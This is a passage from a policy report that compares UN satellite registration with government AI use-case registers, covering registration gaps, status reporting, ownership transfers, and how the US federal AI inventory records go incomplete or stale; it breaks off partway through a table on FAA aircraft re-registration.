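Countries began registering space objects voluntarily under a 1961 United Nations resolution. The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975 and took effect in 1976, made registration a duty for the countries that joined. By October 2023, 75 countries had joined, according to *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which maintains the register. Other countries can still register objects voluntarily.

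A country that launches a satellite, or pays someone else to launch it, must enter the satellite in its national registry. The country becomes the satellite's "State of registry", with legal jurisdiction and control over it, and then sends the details to the UN. A company has to go through its government to submit these details.

Article IV of the Convention requires five items:

- the launching State or States
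- a name or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic orbit, meaning the time it takes to go round once, its tilt to the equator, and its highest and lowest points
- the satellite's general function

The Convention does not require States to report whether a satellite works. At the end of a satellite's life, it requires only that the State of registry notify the UN, "to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable", when the object is no longer in Earth orbit. A satellite in a high orbit can stay there for centuries after it fails, and the State need not report anything during that time.

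The deadline for the first entry is also "as soon as practicable", which governments told UNOOSA could mean anything from days to years. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) found that States usually registered a satellite within one or two years, but that about 140 satellites had waited ten years or longer. The UN then takes more time to process the entries. The United States dated one batch 29 September 2025, and the UN document that passed it on, *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (United Nations, 2025), is dated 23 December. Two months later, UNOOSA still listed the batch as being processed.

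States can report much faster. Russia's letter of 7 July 2023 covered its June launches and gave data on objects that had left orbit that month, according to UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2023).

A State can register an object promptly and still disclose very little. Russia launched Cosmos-2589 on 19 June 2025 and reported it within weeks. The United Nations' *Registration data on space objects launched by the Russian Federation* (2025) describes its function only as assignments for the Ministry of Defence, and puts the lowest point of its orbit 426 kilometres below the Earth's surface. A satellite on that path would crash before completing one orbit, so the figure presumably describes an early stage of the flight. The Convention does not specify when a State should measure the orbit. Jakhu and colleagues found that the United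 States had routinely used this gap to register secret satellites in orbits they occupied only briefly.

They also found plain mistakes. For several American military satellites, someone seems to have entered nautical miles in a field for kilometres. For most satellites, though, the registered orbit agreed very well with American tracking data. Descriptions of function were much worse. The United States, for example, described a photographic spy satellite as a spacecraft for practical uses "such as weather or communications".

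UNOOSA checks that a submission came through official channels and looks for technical problems in the data. But Jakhu and colleagues see nothing in the Convention that lets the UN question whether an entry is true. One national official told UNOOSA that their country's registration office also had no power to inspect or verify anything, although it could ask the operator for clarification.

### Status as an optional extra

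In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that States consider telling the UN about any change of status in operations, such as a satellite ceasing to function, and about the date on which an operator moves a satellite to a disposal orbit, out of the way of working satellites. The resolution expressly does not amend the Convention or authoritatively interpret it, so a State that ignores these recommendations breaks no rule.

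Part B of UNOOSA's model registration form, which covers the recommended additions, has a field for the date when an object is "no longer functional". The instructions define this as the date when the object stops performing operational functions "for the State of registry". Read literally, that would include a working satellite sold abroad, although Part C has separate fields for a new owner or operator. The form has no specific field for a satellite that is on standby, partly broken or working again after a failure.

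The 2023 study is the best evidence of what States do with these fields. UNOOSA collected answers from 46 countries and the European Space Agency (ESA) through questionnaires and interviews. China and Russia did not take part.

Over half of the participants actively monitored the status of their satellites, and participants said that operators had to tell the national authority about any change. But only a few reported these changes to the UN. Fewer than a third of the participants that had joined the Convention said they notified the UN when a satellite left orbit, or would do so, even though the Convention requires this.

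That last figure somewhat understates compliance, because some of the others had not yet had a satellite re-enter the atmosphere. The figures were also self-reported by officials. UNOOSA did not count how many dead satellites had an end date in the register, which would have been a better test.

Even so, the answers suggest where the information gets lost. In many countries the operator knows that its satellite has failed, but it has to tell a ministry or space agency, which then has to send a letter through the foreign ministry. Each office can do its job without anyone being responsible for updating the UN's entry. Countries without their own tracking equipment found it hard to learn of changes at all, and wanted a way to get regular updates.

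A state has also failed to give the Convention's one compulsory notice in a very public case. In January 2007 China destroyed its weather satellite FY-1C in a weapons test, and trackers around the world followed the debris. China had registered the satellite, but Jakhu and colleagues found that it had not told the UN that the satellite was no longer in orbit. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites a year later and reported that it was no longer in orbit, but not why.

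### How complete the register is

States are much better at reporting that a satellite exists. In 2023 UNOOSA counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000 ever launched, or about 92%. UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a slide presentation from September 2025, gives almost the same share, with about 19,928 registered out of 21,750.

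UNOOSA's website gives a lower share than its slides, about 88% in the July 2025 update and about 85% in the February 2026 version. UNOOSA does not explain the difference, and it may be counting different things in the two sources.

Part of the fall may be due to delay. Jakhu and colleagues calculated coverage in July 2017 with two cut-off dates. It was 94.6% for satellites launched by the end of 2014, but 92% for those launched by April 2016, because States had not yet registered the newest ones. Launches have since multiplied, and in February 2026 UNOOSA had 24 submissions waiting. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure for a growing register should therefore give the cut-off date.

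Jonathan McDowell, the astrophysicist among the three authors, updated the count soon afterwards. McDowell, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, lists 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016. (A payload is an object with a job to do, as opposed to a spent rocket stage or debris.) By December 2017, States had registered 7,106 of them, which left 469. McDowell's table *Unregistered Satellites* sorts these by the suspected cause:

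| Suspected cause | Payloads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | 21 payloads from US launches in September and December 2013 |
| The State thought the object did not need an entry | 87 | 43 instrument packages and small sub-satellites |
| Dispute over who should register | 76 | 42 satellites of two international organisations, INTELSAT and INMARSAT |
| The State did not take part, or had not yet begun to | 66 | Satellites from Switzerland, Vietnam and others that had never registered any |
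| Late registration | 63 | 21 Chinese payloads |
| Deliberate omission | 20 | Two Soviet tests of space weapons in 1966 |
| Intermittent participation, for no known reason | 17 | Seven Italian satellites |

These are one group's guesses about why governments did nothing, and some could belong in another row, but the broad pattern would probably hold even if many were wrong. Deliberate secrecy accounts for about 4% of the missing payloads, while accidents account for 30%. In 2013, somebody apparently forgot to register two months of American launches, and ESA apparently forgot all its launches in 2011 and 2012. Another 11 Soviet satellites are missing because a document from the summer of 1970 was lost or never sent.

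The share of deliberate omissions is now likely to grow. In December 2026 McDowell noticed that Russia had told the UN it would no longer provide information on its military satellites. Gohd reports in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (2026) that Russia cited a national law and did not acknowledge that the law conflicts with the Convention. The first satellite it left out was Kosmos-2600, launched on 5 February 2026. Russia had previously registered such satellites, though Mondo's *Rusija prestala da prijavljuje vojne satelite UN* (2026) points out that the entries usually disclosed only that they served the defence ministry.

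### When several countries could register

Disputes over who should register are the most relevant part of the table for AI, because AI systems also involve several parties. A satellite can have four or more launching States, since the term covers a State that launches it, a State that procures the launch, and a State whose territory or facility the launch uses. The Convention requires these States to agree on which one will register the satellite, but it has no fallback if they don't.

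The case of BSAT-2b shows how an accident can disrupt plans for registering a satellite. In 2001 an Ariane rocket, operated from French territory, put it into the wrong orbit. It was supposed to pass into Japanese ownership, but the contract provided for delivery in orbit, so it remained the property of its American manufacturer. Japan had no reason to register a satellite it had never received, and as far as Jakhu and colleagues can tell, American officials did not realise that it was still American.

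The INTELSAT satellites were missing from the register for a different reason. INTELSAT was an international organisation with its headquarters in the United States. The United States registered INTELSAT's satellites until 1981, then stopped, apparently because it thought an international organisation had to register its own. But INTELSAT had never accepted the Convention and had no registry, so 28 satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 were not registered. INTELSAT later became a private company, and the United States registers the company's new satellites. As of 2018, nobody had registered the 28 older ones, which were all still in orbit, though most no longer worked.

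Governments in the UNOOSA study mostly try to settle which country will register a satellite before it is launched. Many look for the country that controls the satellite, the one with its "hands on the joystick". One country has changed its law to replace this technical test with a legal one, which looks for the country with authority over whoever controls the satellite. Countries with launch sites generally refuse to register their foreign customers' satellites, though a few have done so reluctantly to avoid an "orphan satellite" that no country has registered.

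Launch companies can help by requiring an agreed State of registry before they will launch, as some do. This is probably the easiest time to reach agreement, because the owner badly wants the launch to go ahead and everyone involved is already exchanging documents.

### Sales in orbit

A satellite that is sold after launch causes more trouble, because the Convention allows only a launching State to be the State of registry, and the buyer's country may have had no part in the launch.

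When Britain handed Hong Kong over to China in 1997, the transfer of satellite registrations went fairly smoothly. Britain told the UN that three satellites, AsiaSat 1, Apstar 1 and Apstar 1A, had left its registry, and China told the UN that it had added them to its own. China could do this because it was a launching State for all three. But according to McDowell's table, a fourth satellite, AsiaSat 3, ended up on neither country's registry.

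The Netherlands handled the satellites NSS-6 and NSS-7 differently. A Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, received them in orbit in 2002 after they were launched from French territory. The Dutch government accepted responsibility for operating them but denied that it had to register them, because it did not consider itself a launching State. Several years later, it told the UN under a different treaty that the satellites were on its national registry, and specified that they were not registered with the UN.

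Jakhu and colleagues reject the Dutch argument because the company had bought both the satellites and their launches, which would make the Netherlands a State that procured a launch. They may well be right about the law. But the answer the Netherlands eventually gave was more useful than the legal argument to someone trying to find out who was responsible, because it identified the country that supervised the satellites, even though the Netherlands refused the treaty's title for that role.

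The General Assembly's 2007 resolution takes this practical approach. It recommends that, after a change in supervision, the State of registry work with the new supervising State to report the date, the new owner or operator, and any change of position or function. This separates who launched a satellite from who runs it now. Reporting is still voluntary, and one State of registry told UNOOSA that a transfer had surprised it because the companies had never mentioned their plans.

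Some countries have added safeguards. One requires a seller to provide a letter from the buyer promising that the buyer's State will register the satellite and notify the UN. Others keep a "supplementary registry" of satellites in which they have an interest but for which they are not the State of registry. A country could use one to track a satellite that its companies still operate after selling it abroad. Another participant stressed the need to keep the full history of a transferred satellite.

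### Constellations

Companies now launch large constellations of satellites that together provide one service. Governments asked UNOOSA whether to register these satellites individually or in the batches launched on one rocket. The Convention provides only for registering single satellites. Several governments expect to license in batches but register individually, and the main practical change so far is that some of them send the UN a spreadsheet.

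Even a small batch of satellites can cause confusion. One country based its registration numbers on its licences, so it gave the same number to two satellites it had licensed together.

Planned satellites are even harder to count. Fraire and York (2026), in *A Registry of Announced, Filed and Deployed Satellite Constellations*, complain that widely quoted totals mix satellites in orbit with those that are authorised, awaiting a regulator's decision or only announced. For a single constellation, the counts in these categories can differ by orders of magnitude. Their proposal, like Reilly's, is an Internet-Draft. It is for a separate list and would not change the UN register.

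### What observers can see

Everything in the UN register is declared status, because it comes from the responsible State. Observed status comes from people who watch the sky.

The US Space Force publishes the main catalogue of tracked objects, including debris. The catalogue had used all its five-digit numbers by 11 July 2026, according to *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* on CelesTrak, an independent website that republishes the data. McDowell's General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT) explains that the Space Force catalogue gives a cover name and launch date for some American and allied military satellites, but no orbit or re-entry date.

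Tracking shows where an object is, but someone still has to work out whether it is doing anything. CelesTrak gives each satellite one of eight status codes:

| Code | Meaning | Does CelesTrak count it as active? |
|---|---|---|
| + | Operational | Yes |
| P | Partially operational | Yes |
| B | Backup or standby, after earlier use | Yes |
| S | Spare, new and awaiting full activation | Yes |
| X | Extended mission | Yes |
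| - | Nonoperational | No |
| D | Decayed, meaning it has left orbit | No |
| ? | Unknown | No |

A satellite can be "active" in this sense without having power or being able to communicate. Some satellites used to measure the Earth's shape only reflect laser light sent from the ground, so they can work for decades with nothing switched on.

McDowell's catalogue, GCAT, uses dates instead. According to its notes, one date marks the end of a satellite's main operations and another marks when it permanently stopped working, so a satellite with only the first date may be on standby or partly working. McDowell's satellite counts have separate categories for active satellites built to manoeuvre, active satellites not built to manoeuvre, and dead satellites. The UN form's single date for "no longer functional" would not capture most of these distinctions.

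Movement is the most useful evidence of whether a satellite still works. A satellite that regularly fires its engines to hold its orbit is almost certainly working, and if it stops firing them and begins to drift, it may have failed. Loss of control over its orientation is another sign of failure. CASTOR, a catalogue of optical observations, labels a satellite inactive when it no longer functions and nobody is controlling its orientation. Radio signals and news from the operator also help.

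This evidence is weakest for small satellites without engines, which follow the same path whether or not they still work. In GCAT's *Active Catalog Column Descriptions* (2025), McDowell warns that he updates satellites' active status only infrequently, and that the status is often a guess for satellites that do not actively manoeuvre.

Observers sometimes cannot tell which satellite they are looking at. A single rocket may release many cubesats, which are small satellites built to a standard size. McDowell (2020) describes the resulting "unmatched cubesats", where trackers might see five objects and know the names of five satellites but not which is which. Nobody could then match an owner's status report to the right object, even if the report was correct.

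Observers also disagree about what counts as working. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American research and advocacy group, has published its own database of active satellites. UCS removed a Japanese satellite called Stars, or Kukai, when its scientific mission ended. It later changed its mind about which activity mattered and decided to put the satellite back because it was still in use for amateur radio.

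Declared status has a different weakness, because the party declaring it may benefit from what it reports. An operator can keep a valuable position in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, only by occupying it with an active satellite. UCS notes that this gives operators a reason to claim that a satellite still works when it no longer provides useful capacity. Outside observers don't have this incentive, but they may have to guess a satellite's status.

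The two kinds of information are most useful together, and UNOOSA has combined them in a public index. Details from States' registrations appear as normal text, while those from other sources, such as the American catalogue and the media, are in square brackets and highlighted in green, so readers can see which facts a State has declared. The index also includes satellites that nobody has registered, so a government can find any it has missed. In early 2026, the index was offline because of changes to UNOOSA's website.

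Russia's recent decision shows that observers can replace only part of a state's register entry. According to Geekweek's *Co Rosja wysyła na orbitę?* (2026), observers identified nine objects from the Kosmos-2600 launch without any Russian entry, and the orbits suggested reconnaissance. McDowell told Space.com that trackers can infer that an undeclared satellite is military but do not know what Russia calls it. They also cannot confirm its purpose.

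### How far the comparison with AI goes

The resemblance is closest on who is responsible. The benefits tool, like many satellites, had several parties behind it. BSAT-2b and the INTELSAT satellites went unregistered even though every party knew that they existed. AI systems are likely to go unregistered in the same way if each party can assume that another will file. Jakhu and colleagues suggest that the launch provider should have to register when the parties disagree, and the rules of an AI registry could likewise specify which party must file by default.

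The INTELSAT case also weakens the argument that a lasting institution solves the problem. States rarely dissolve, but the organisation that owned those satellites was restructured, and its host country then declined to take responsibility for the earlier ones. An AI company that restructures could leave its older systems in the same position.

Satellites also remain dangerous after use. A dead satellite cannot steer away from a collision, so other operators need to know that it has stopped responding. The danger comes more often from a satellite wrongly believed to be working than from one wrongly believed to be dead. AI systems are only partly like this, because a model file on a disk does no harm while nobody runs it. The danger in AI usually comes from a system that people wrongly believe is off, like the welfare office's forgotten agent.

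AI systems are harder than satellites to observe independently. McDowell could find 469 missing payloads because he had an independent list of what was in orbit, built largely from American tracking data. The Convention also relies on outside knowledge. Article VI requires members, especially those with tracking facilities, to help a State identify an object that has damaged it when registration has not been enough. Nobody has an equivalent list of AI systems. Outsiders can test a public chatbot by sending it a message, but the benefits tool runs inside a welfare office, where they cannot observe it. To establish its observed status, someone would need access to the office's logs or the right to inspect them.

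The other major difference is that AI models can be copied. A satellite is in one place, so its registry entry can be closed permanently once it has burned up in the atmosphere. When a developer deletes its last copy of an open-weight model, thousands of other people may still have theirs. Satellites also have to pass through a launch site, where a government or launch company can ask who will register them. A company that rents a model through the developer's service passes a similar checkpoint, but someone who downloads a model does not.

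These differences mostly suggest that status would be harder to keep accurate in an AI registry than in the UN's. States have relatively few satellites, which are expensive to launch and are watched by outsiders, yet most participants in UNOOSA's study did not send the one end-of-life notice that the Convention requires. But a national regulator can fine a software company that does not report withdrawing a product, while the UN depends on governments' goodwill and cannot fine the United States for forgetting to report two months of launches.

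## How records become incomplete or stale

The best evidence on how an AI register ages comes from the US federal inventory, which the first Trump administration ordered in December 2020 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. Agencies must file every year, and the government has published three consolidated editions, so researchers can compare what an agency wrote about the same system at different times. Each entry covers one use of AI by an agency, so it is roughly a record of one deployment. The consolidated list had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025.

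The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the early inventories, those for fiscal year 2022. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, of which only about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories, and some had left out the life-cycle stage, so readers could not tell a planned system from a working one. OMB, the White House budget office that runs the inventory, has since rewritten the form, and agencies leave fewer required answers blank. The remaining faults have several causes, and filling in the form more carefully would fix only some of them.

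### Deciding what belongs on the list

NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. The agency told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much, and that it had started to list research and development uses it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The inventory generally exempts basic and applied research unless the agency means to turn it into an application for its own use, and agencies have long found it hard to tell which research is exempt.

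NASA's coverage in 2024 was about 4% if the extra uses already belonged on the register that year, but it may have been complete if the rules excluded them. Nobody can measure coverage until the register's keeper has settled what it should include. Leaving NASA out of both years cuts the growth in the federal total from 69% to 51%.

Even the 69% growth figure depends on which copy of the 2024 inventory is the baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105% because it started from 1,757 uses. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) had reported the same total in January 2025, when OMB's list covered 37 agencies. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a later total of 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, so the first copy lacked at least 376 entries that OMB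 later included.

Agencies also disagree about what counts as one use. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), some listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as uses of AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. GAO found in 2023 that two inventories included uses the agencies later decided were not AI. These incorrect entries inflate the total, while other systems are missing from it.

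In 2025, OMB let agencies report everyday commercial AI, such as tools that summarise long documents, on a separate form instead of the main list, because it considered an entry for every such use impracticable. This is a sensible way to save work, and agencies must still list any high-impact use individually. But 37 of the 45 agencies that used the form named Microsoft Copilot, and the form does not record what data they give Copilot or who checks its answers.

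In Europe, a narrow definition of AI may exclude systems that affect people's lives. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, as examples of techniques that are not AI. If the benefits tool had scored claims with one of these methods instead of a language model, it might not need an entry in the EU database, even though the claimants it flagged would face the same extra checks.

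Cities and agencies can also choose to publish their least controversial systems. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Cath and Jansen, who found that the first Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered largely uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Peljto and colleagues also examined two German registers and found no systems from the federal criminal police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

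### Four stages and a footnote

The OMB guidance for 2025 requires agencies to put each use in one of four stages:

| Stage | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or acquiring it |
| Pilot | The agency has deployed it in a limited test |
| Deployed | The agency is actively authorising or using it to support its work |
| Retired | It was in the previous year's inventory, but the agency has since stopped developing or using it |

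According to a footnote, an agency may drop a retired use after listing it once more, in the inventory following the year in which the use was operational.

This keeps many retired systems in the inventory for one more edition. But a tool that an agency bought in February and scrapped in October might never appear, because "retired" applies only to uses in the previous inventory. The footnote is also unclear about projects that an agency abandoned before launch. The definition includes them, but the duty to list a retired use refers to the year in which it was operational, and these projects were never operational.

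An entry can also disappear without ever having the label, because the guidance lets agencies remove earlier entries that no longer meet the inclusion criteria. The guidance also lets agencies delete the identifier column from the files they publish, so the ban on reusing a retired use's number may not help the public.

Keeping retired entries can make a list grow faster than the use of AI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed 367 uses in 2025, up from 227 in 2024, and marked 72 of the 367 as retired. MeriTalk reports that the rest were 138 deployed, 21 in pilot and 136 in pre-deployment, though it puts the 2024 total at 229. The list grew by about 62%, but the number of uses in operation only rose from 130 to 138. If the VA now drops the 72 retired uses and changes nothing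 else, its next list will be a fifth shorter, even though the number of uses in operation will be the same.

One of the 72 was a tool called MARS, intended to sort computer support tickets and find any that might affect patient safety. The VA listed it as "initiated" in 2024 and as retired in 2025, so it may never have handled a real ticket.

Across the government, agencies marked about 9% of uses as retired. An independent website, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The remaining 338 of the 3,611 entries have none of these four labels, probably because agencies left the stage blank or wrote something not on OMB's list. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found 63 such entries among the 1,332 that they could trace back to 2024.

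The missing stages affect any count or percentage based on stage. Brookings reports that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage are in pilot or pre-deployment. By the website's counts, the share is 59% of labelled entries but 53% of all entries. The number of deployed uses could be between 1,040 and 1,378.

### The same uses a year later

A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over. Das and colleagues chose the word because each edition of the inventory replaces the last, and readers have to piece the history together themselves.

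The researchers had to match uses across the two years without relying on identifiers, because the 2024 file had none and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked them. They first paired entries with matching titles. For the rest, a program scored how similar the titles, descriptions and offices were, and one researcher reviewed the 186 most promising pairs and accepted 170. In total, they found 1,332 uses that appeared in both years.

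That leaves 801 entries from 2024, or 38% of that year's list, without a match. Agencies may have renamed, merged or split some of these uses. They could also drop any they had already listed as retired. A use that ended after the 2024 inventory should normally have been listed as retired in 2025, but the public files do not show how many of the 801 should have been.

For the uses they could match, the researchers compared the stages in the two years. They grouped the five stages on the 2024 form to fit the four on the 2025 form:

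| Stage in 2025 | Pre-deployment in 2024 | Pilot in 2024 | Deployed in 2024 | Retired in 2024 | Blank or other in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 269 | 21 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 313 |
| Pilot | 51 | 62 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 119 |
| Deployed | 75 | 51 | 450 | 2 | 1 | 579 |
| Retired | 128 | 29 | 80 | 21 | 0 | 258 |
| Blank or other | 20 | 8 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 63 |
| **Total** | 543 | 171 | 584 | 26 | 8 | 1,332 |

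Only 80 of the 258 retired uses had been deployed a year earlier, while 128 had still been in pre-deployment. A few of those 128 may have gone live and closed between the two editions, which a yearly list would not show. Even so, reading "retired" as "switched off" would probably greatly overstate how many working systems agencies had closed.

Another 33 uses had been deployed in 2024 but had no usable stage in 2025. This is a small number, but the newest inventory doesn't show whether agencies still use these systems.

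Agencies had already listed 26 of the matched uses as retired in 2024. They listed 21 of these as retired again, although the rules required only one such listing. Three others were now listed as pilots or deployed systems. Their old entries may have been correct and gone out of date when agencies revived the projects, or they may have been wrong from the start because officials chose the wrong label. The form has no field for explaining the change.

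Agencies reported that 450 of the 584 uses deployed in 2024 were still deployed in 2025. Das and colleagues relied on these reports and did not inspect the systems, so they could not test whether this was true. Officials who copied their 2024 answers without checking would have reported the same thing.

### When the questions change

For each use of AI, OMB asked for 10 pieces of information in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. After 2024 it stopped asking for the retirement date, so the 2025 inventory shows that the VA retired MARS but not when.

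The changes also make it hard to tell what a blank means. Agencies called 445 uses high-impact in 2025, meaning the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. On the independent website, 318 of these, or 71%, have no answer about testing before deployment, and the site treats the blanks as agencies staying silent. But OMB required that answer only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. The figures in Das and colleagues imply that about 227 uses met that condition, and that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of them.

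The rate of missing answers to a required question like this is therefore probably closer to 45% than 71%. That is still bad, and agencies often answered one required question but not another. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required risk management information.

A new edition can also contain less information about a system that has not changed. In 2024 the VA described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model. In 2025 it left blank the questions about data, demographic features and personal information. Das and colleagues found nothing to indicate that the system had changed.

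In 2025, the VA left the question about personal information blank for all 159 uses that required an answer, after answering it for nearly all of them the year before. The Department of Justice went from no answers to a complete set. Such large changes at single departments most likely reflect how each department's staff handled the form, rather than changes in the systems.

Federal information systems need a security approval called an authority to operate. In 2024, the Department of the Interior reported that most of its AI uses had one. In 2025, it reported that most did not, and the answers for 52 uses matched across the two years changed from yes to no. It seems unlikely that so many systems lost their approval. Officials may have interpreted the question differently in the two years, because the approval often belongs to a larger system that contains the AI. A reader can't tell which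 year's answers to trust.

Reclassifying a system can remove questions from its record. In 2024 agencies labeled uses as affecting rights, safety or both, and in 2025 OMB replaced these labels with a single high-impact category. Of the 272 matched uses with one of the older labels, 44 fell outside the new category, so their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

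OMB required a written justification when an agency presumed that a use was high-impact and then decided it was not, but none when an agency simply classed the use as not high-impact. Of the 28 uses that moved directly into that class, 18 had no explanation. The required explanations were often uninformative. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the presumed category.

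Some of these changes may have been right, because the new definition is narrower, but officials applied it inconsistently. Two parts of the Justice Department listed PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classified its use as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may use the scores differently, but it is odd that the one that runs the prisons chose the lower classification.

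### Snapshots and replacements

The 2025 inventory was already months old when OMB published the consolidated version in April 2026. Agencies had to submit their lists by 22 December 2025 and post them on their own websites by 28 January 2026, later than planned because of a 43-day government shutdown. Even if every entry was accurate in December, some would have been out of date by April.

Agencies may update their own lists at any time. OMB encourages this but requires updates between editions only to reflect compliance with the rules for high-impact uses. An agency's website and the consolidated file can therefore disagree. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security retired four uses, including one called Hurricane Score. The department had acknowledged in the 2025 inventory that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. Someone affected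 by the score who checked only the April consolidated file would not learn that the department had stopped using it.

An agency can also publish several versions of its list. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers the 2025 inventory as a spreadsheet dated 4 May and a plain data file dated 7 April, after a first release in February. Someone who downloads the data file may get an older version without realising it.

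Canada will soon replace its first national register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in that register, from 42 federal institutions, to find out how well it described the people and procedures around each system. Each entry has fields for an identifier, a status, a date, and the system's users, capabilities, data sources and developer.

One study of a registry found that institutions used 86% of the listed systems internally to improve efficiency. The entries covered technical capabilities much better than the judgement and training staff needed, or how staff dealt with uncertain results. A reader could therefore learn what a system was supposed to do without learning whether an official could overrule it. The study covered only one edition of the registry, so it could not show whether institutions kept the status field up to date.

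The second edition of Canada's register is due by the end of 2026. If it keeps the existing identifiers, researchers would be able to follow systems from one edition to the next. Das and colleagues expect the problems they found in the United States to recur unless Canada carries identifiers forward and records which fields have changed.

A register that accepts updates all year may be no more current than one updated yearly. The Dutch entry for Skal's inspection algorithm does not show whether anyone has checked it since June 2024, and the British entry for the police domestic-abuse tool was out of date three years after publication. A yearly deadline at least forces someone to look at the list. Without one, an official has to remember the old entry when a project ends, when the people who wrote it are likely to be moving on to other work.

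### Updates that nobody has to make

Germany's Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), the voluntary federal register, started in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation. By May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and another 205 that agencies were planning or closing down. Active systems therefore made up about 36% of its entries. (Peljto and colleagues put the share at two thirds in a footnote, which does not match their own counts.) Because the 205 combines planned systems with those being closed down, it is a poor measure of how many have closed.

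MaKI has a field for the date an agency takes a system out of service. But Peljto and colleagues found no published deadlines for new entries, duties to update old ones or steps for reviewing them. They couldn't tell from outside whether anyone reminds agencies to update an entry or asks for a final update when a system closes. They also found that the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation, and the keeper of a voluntary register has little power to demand one.

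Similarly, in Nieuwenhuizen's study, which Peljto and colleagues review, only 5% of public bodies' entries in the Dutch register included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Readers cannot tell how many of the other organisations carried out an assessment without publishing it.

U.S. law makes each agency responsible for its inventory, but the agency must still assign the work. In 2023, GAO recommended that 12 agencies complete unfinished AI duties, including planning annual inventory updates. Agencies later wrote plans for complying with OMB's 2024 rules, but nearly half did not explain how they would make their inventories comprehensive, according to research that Das and colleagues cite. Without such a plan, the official who compiles the inventory may learn only about the systems that other offices happen to mention.

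Agencies also face few consequences for a poor inventory. The OMB guidance for 2025 sets deadlines but no penalty for leaving out a system or failing to record its closure. GAO can only make recommendations. In 2023, it recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security sent its new inventory in response, but GAO found that gaps remained. In September 2025, almost two years later, GAO reported that the VA had still not updated its inventory as recommended.

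An accurate entry, by contrast, can create work. An agency that labels a system high-impact must follow minimum risk-management practices or stop using the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. FedScoop reports that around that date, some agencies added detail to their inventories while others removed the high-impact label. After the deadline, the VA completed its answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require those answers.

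An agency may have good reason to change a system's label after a closer look, and these cases don't prove that any agency was trying to avoid the rules. Most of the gaps in the inventory seem to come from neglect or confusion, just as accidents explain far more missing satellites than secrecy does. But an agency that lists a risky system accurately takes on extra duties, while one that omits it or gives it a milder label may hear nothing from OMB. The missing entries are therefore unlikely to be a random sample, and may include a disproportionate number of the systems the public has most reason to ask about.

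## Registration rules that keep entries current

Aircraft owners, drug companies and medical researchers in the United States must keep their entries in public registers up to date, but many have failed to do so. The agencies that run these registers have tried several remedies. Some of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from outside audits, but much of it comes from the agencies' own estimates.

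### Aircraft registrations that expire

In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that a third of its records for about 357,000 aircraft were inaccurate. Owners had sold or scrapped their aircraft, changed address or died without anyone telling the registry. FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) explains that owners already had to report such changes, but the number of doubtful records grew every year.

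The FAA had also tried regular reports. Owners had to file one every year from 1970 to 1978, and from 1980 they had to file one whenever a record had gone three years without certain kinds of activity. The FAA could revoke the registration of anyone who didn't reply, but many of its letters and revocation orders came back undelivered. It then kept those aircraft on the register, because a new owner might still be flying them and the FAA did not want to give the same number to a second aircraft. Eventually the FAA told owners on the form not to return it if nothing had changed, so officials could not tell whether an owner who didn't reply had nothing to report or had died.

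The 2010 rule made aircraft registrations expire unless owners renewed them, so the FAA no longer has to prove that anything is wrong before a registration ends. All existing registrations expired on a schedule spread over three years, and owners had to register again. New certificates lasted three years. The FAA sends two reminders before the expiry date and waits about 90 days after it before cancelling the aircraft's number. It then keeps the number out of use for five years, in case the old aircraft is still flying.

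The FAA compared the likely results of different renewal periods:

| Option | Estimated error rate | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
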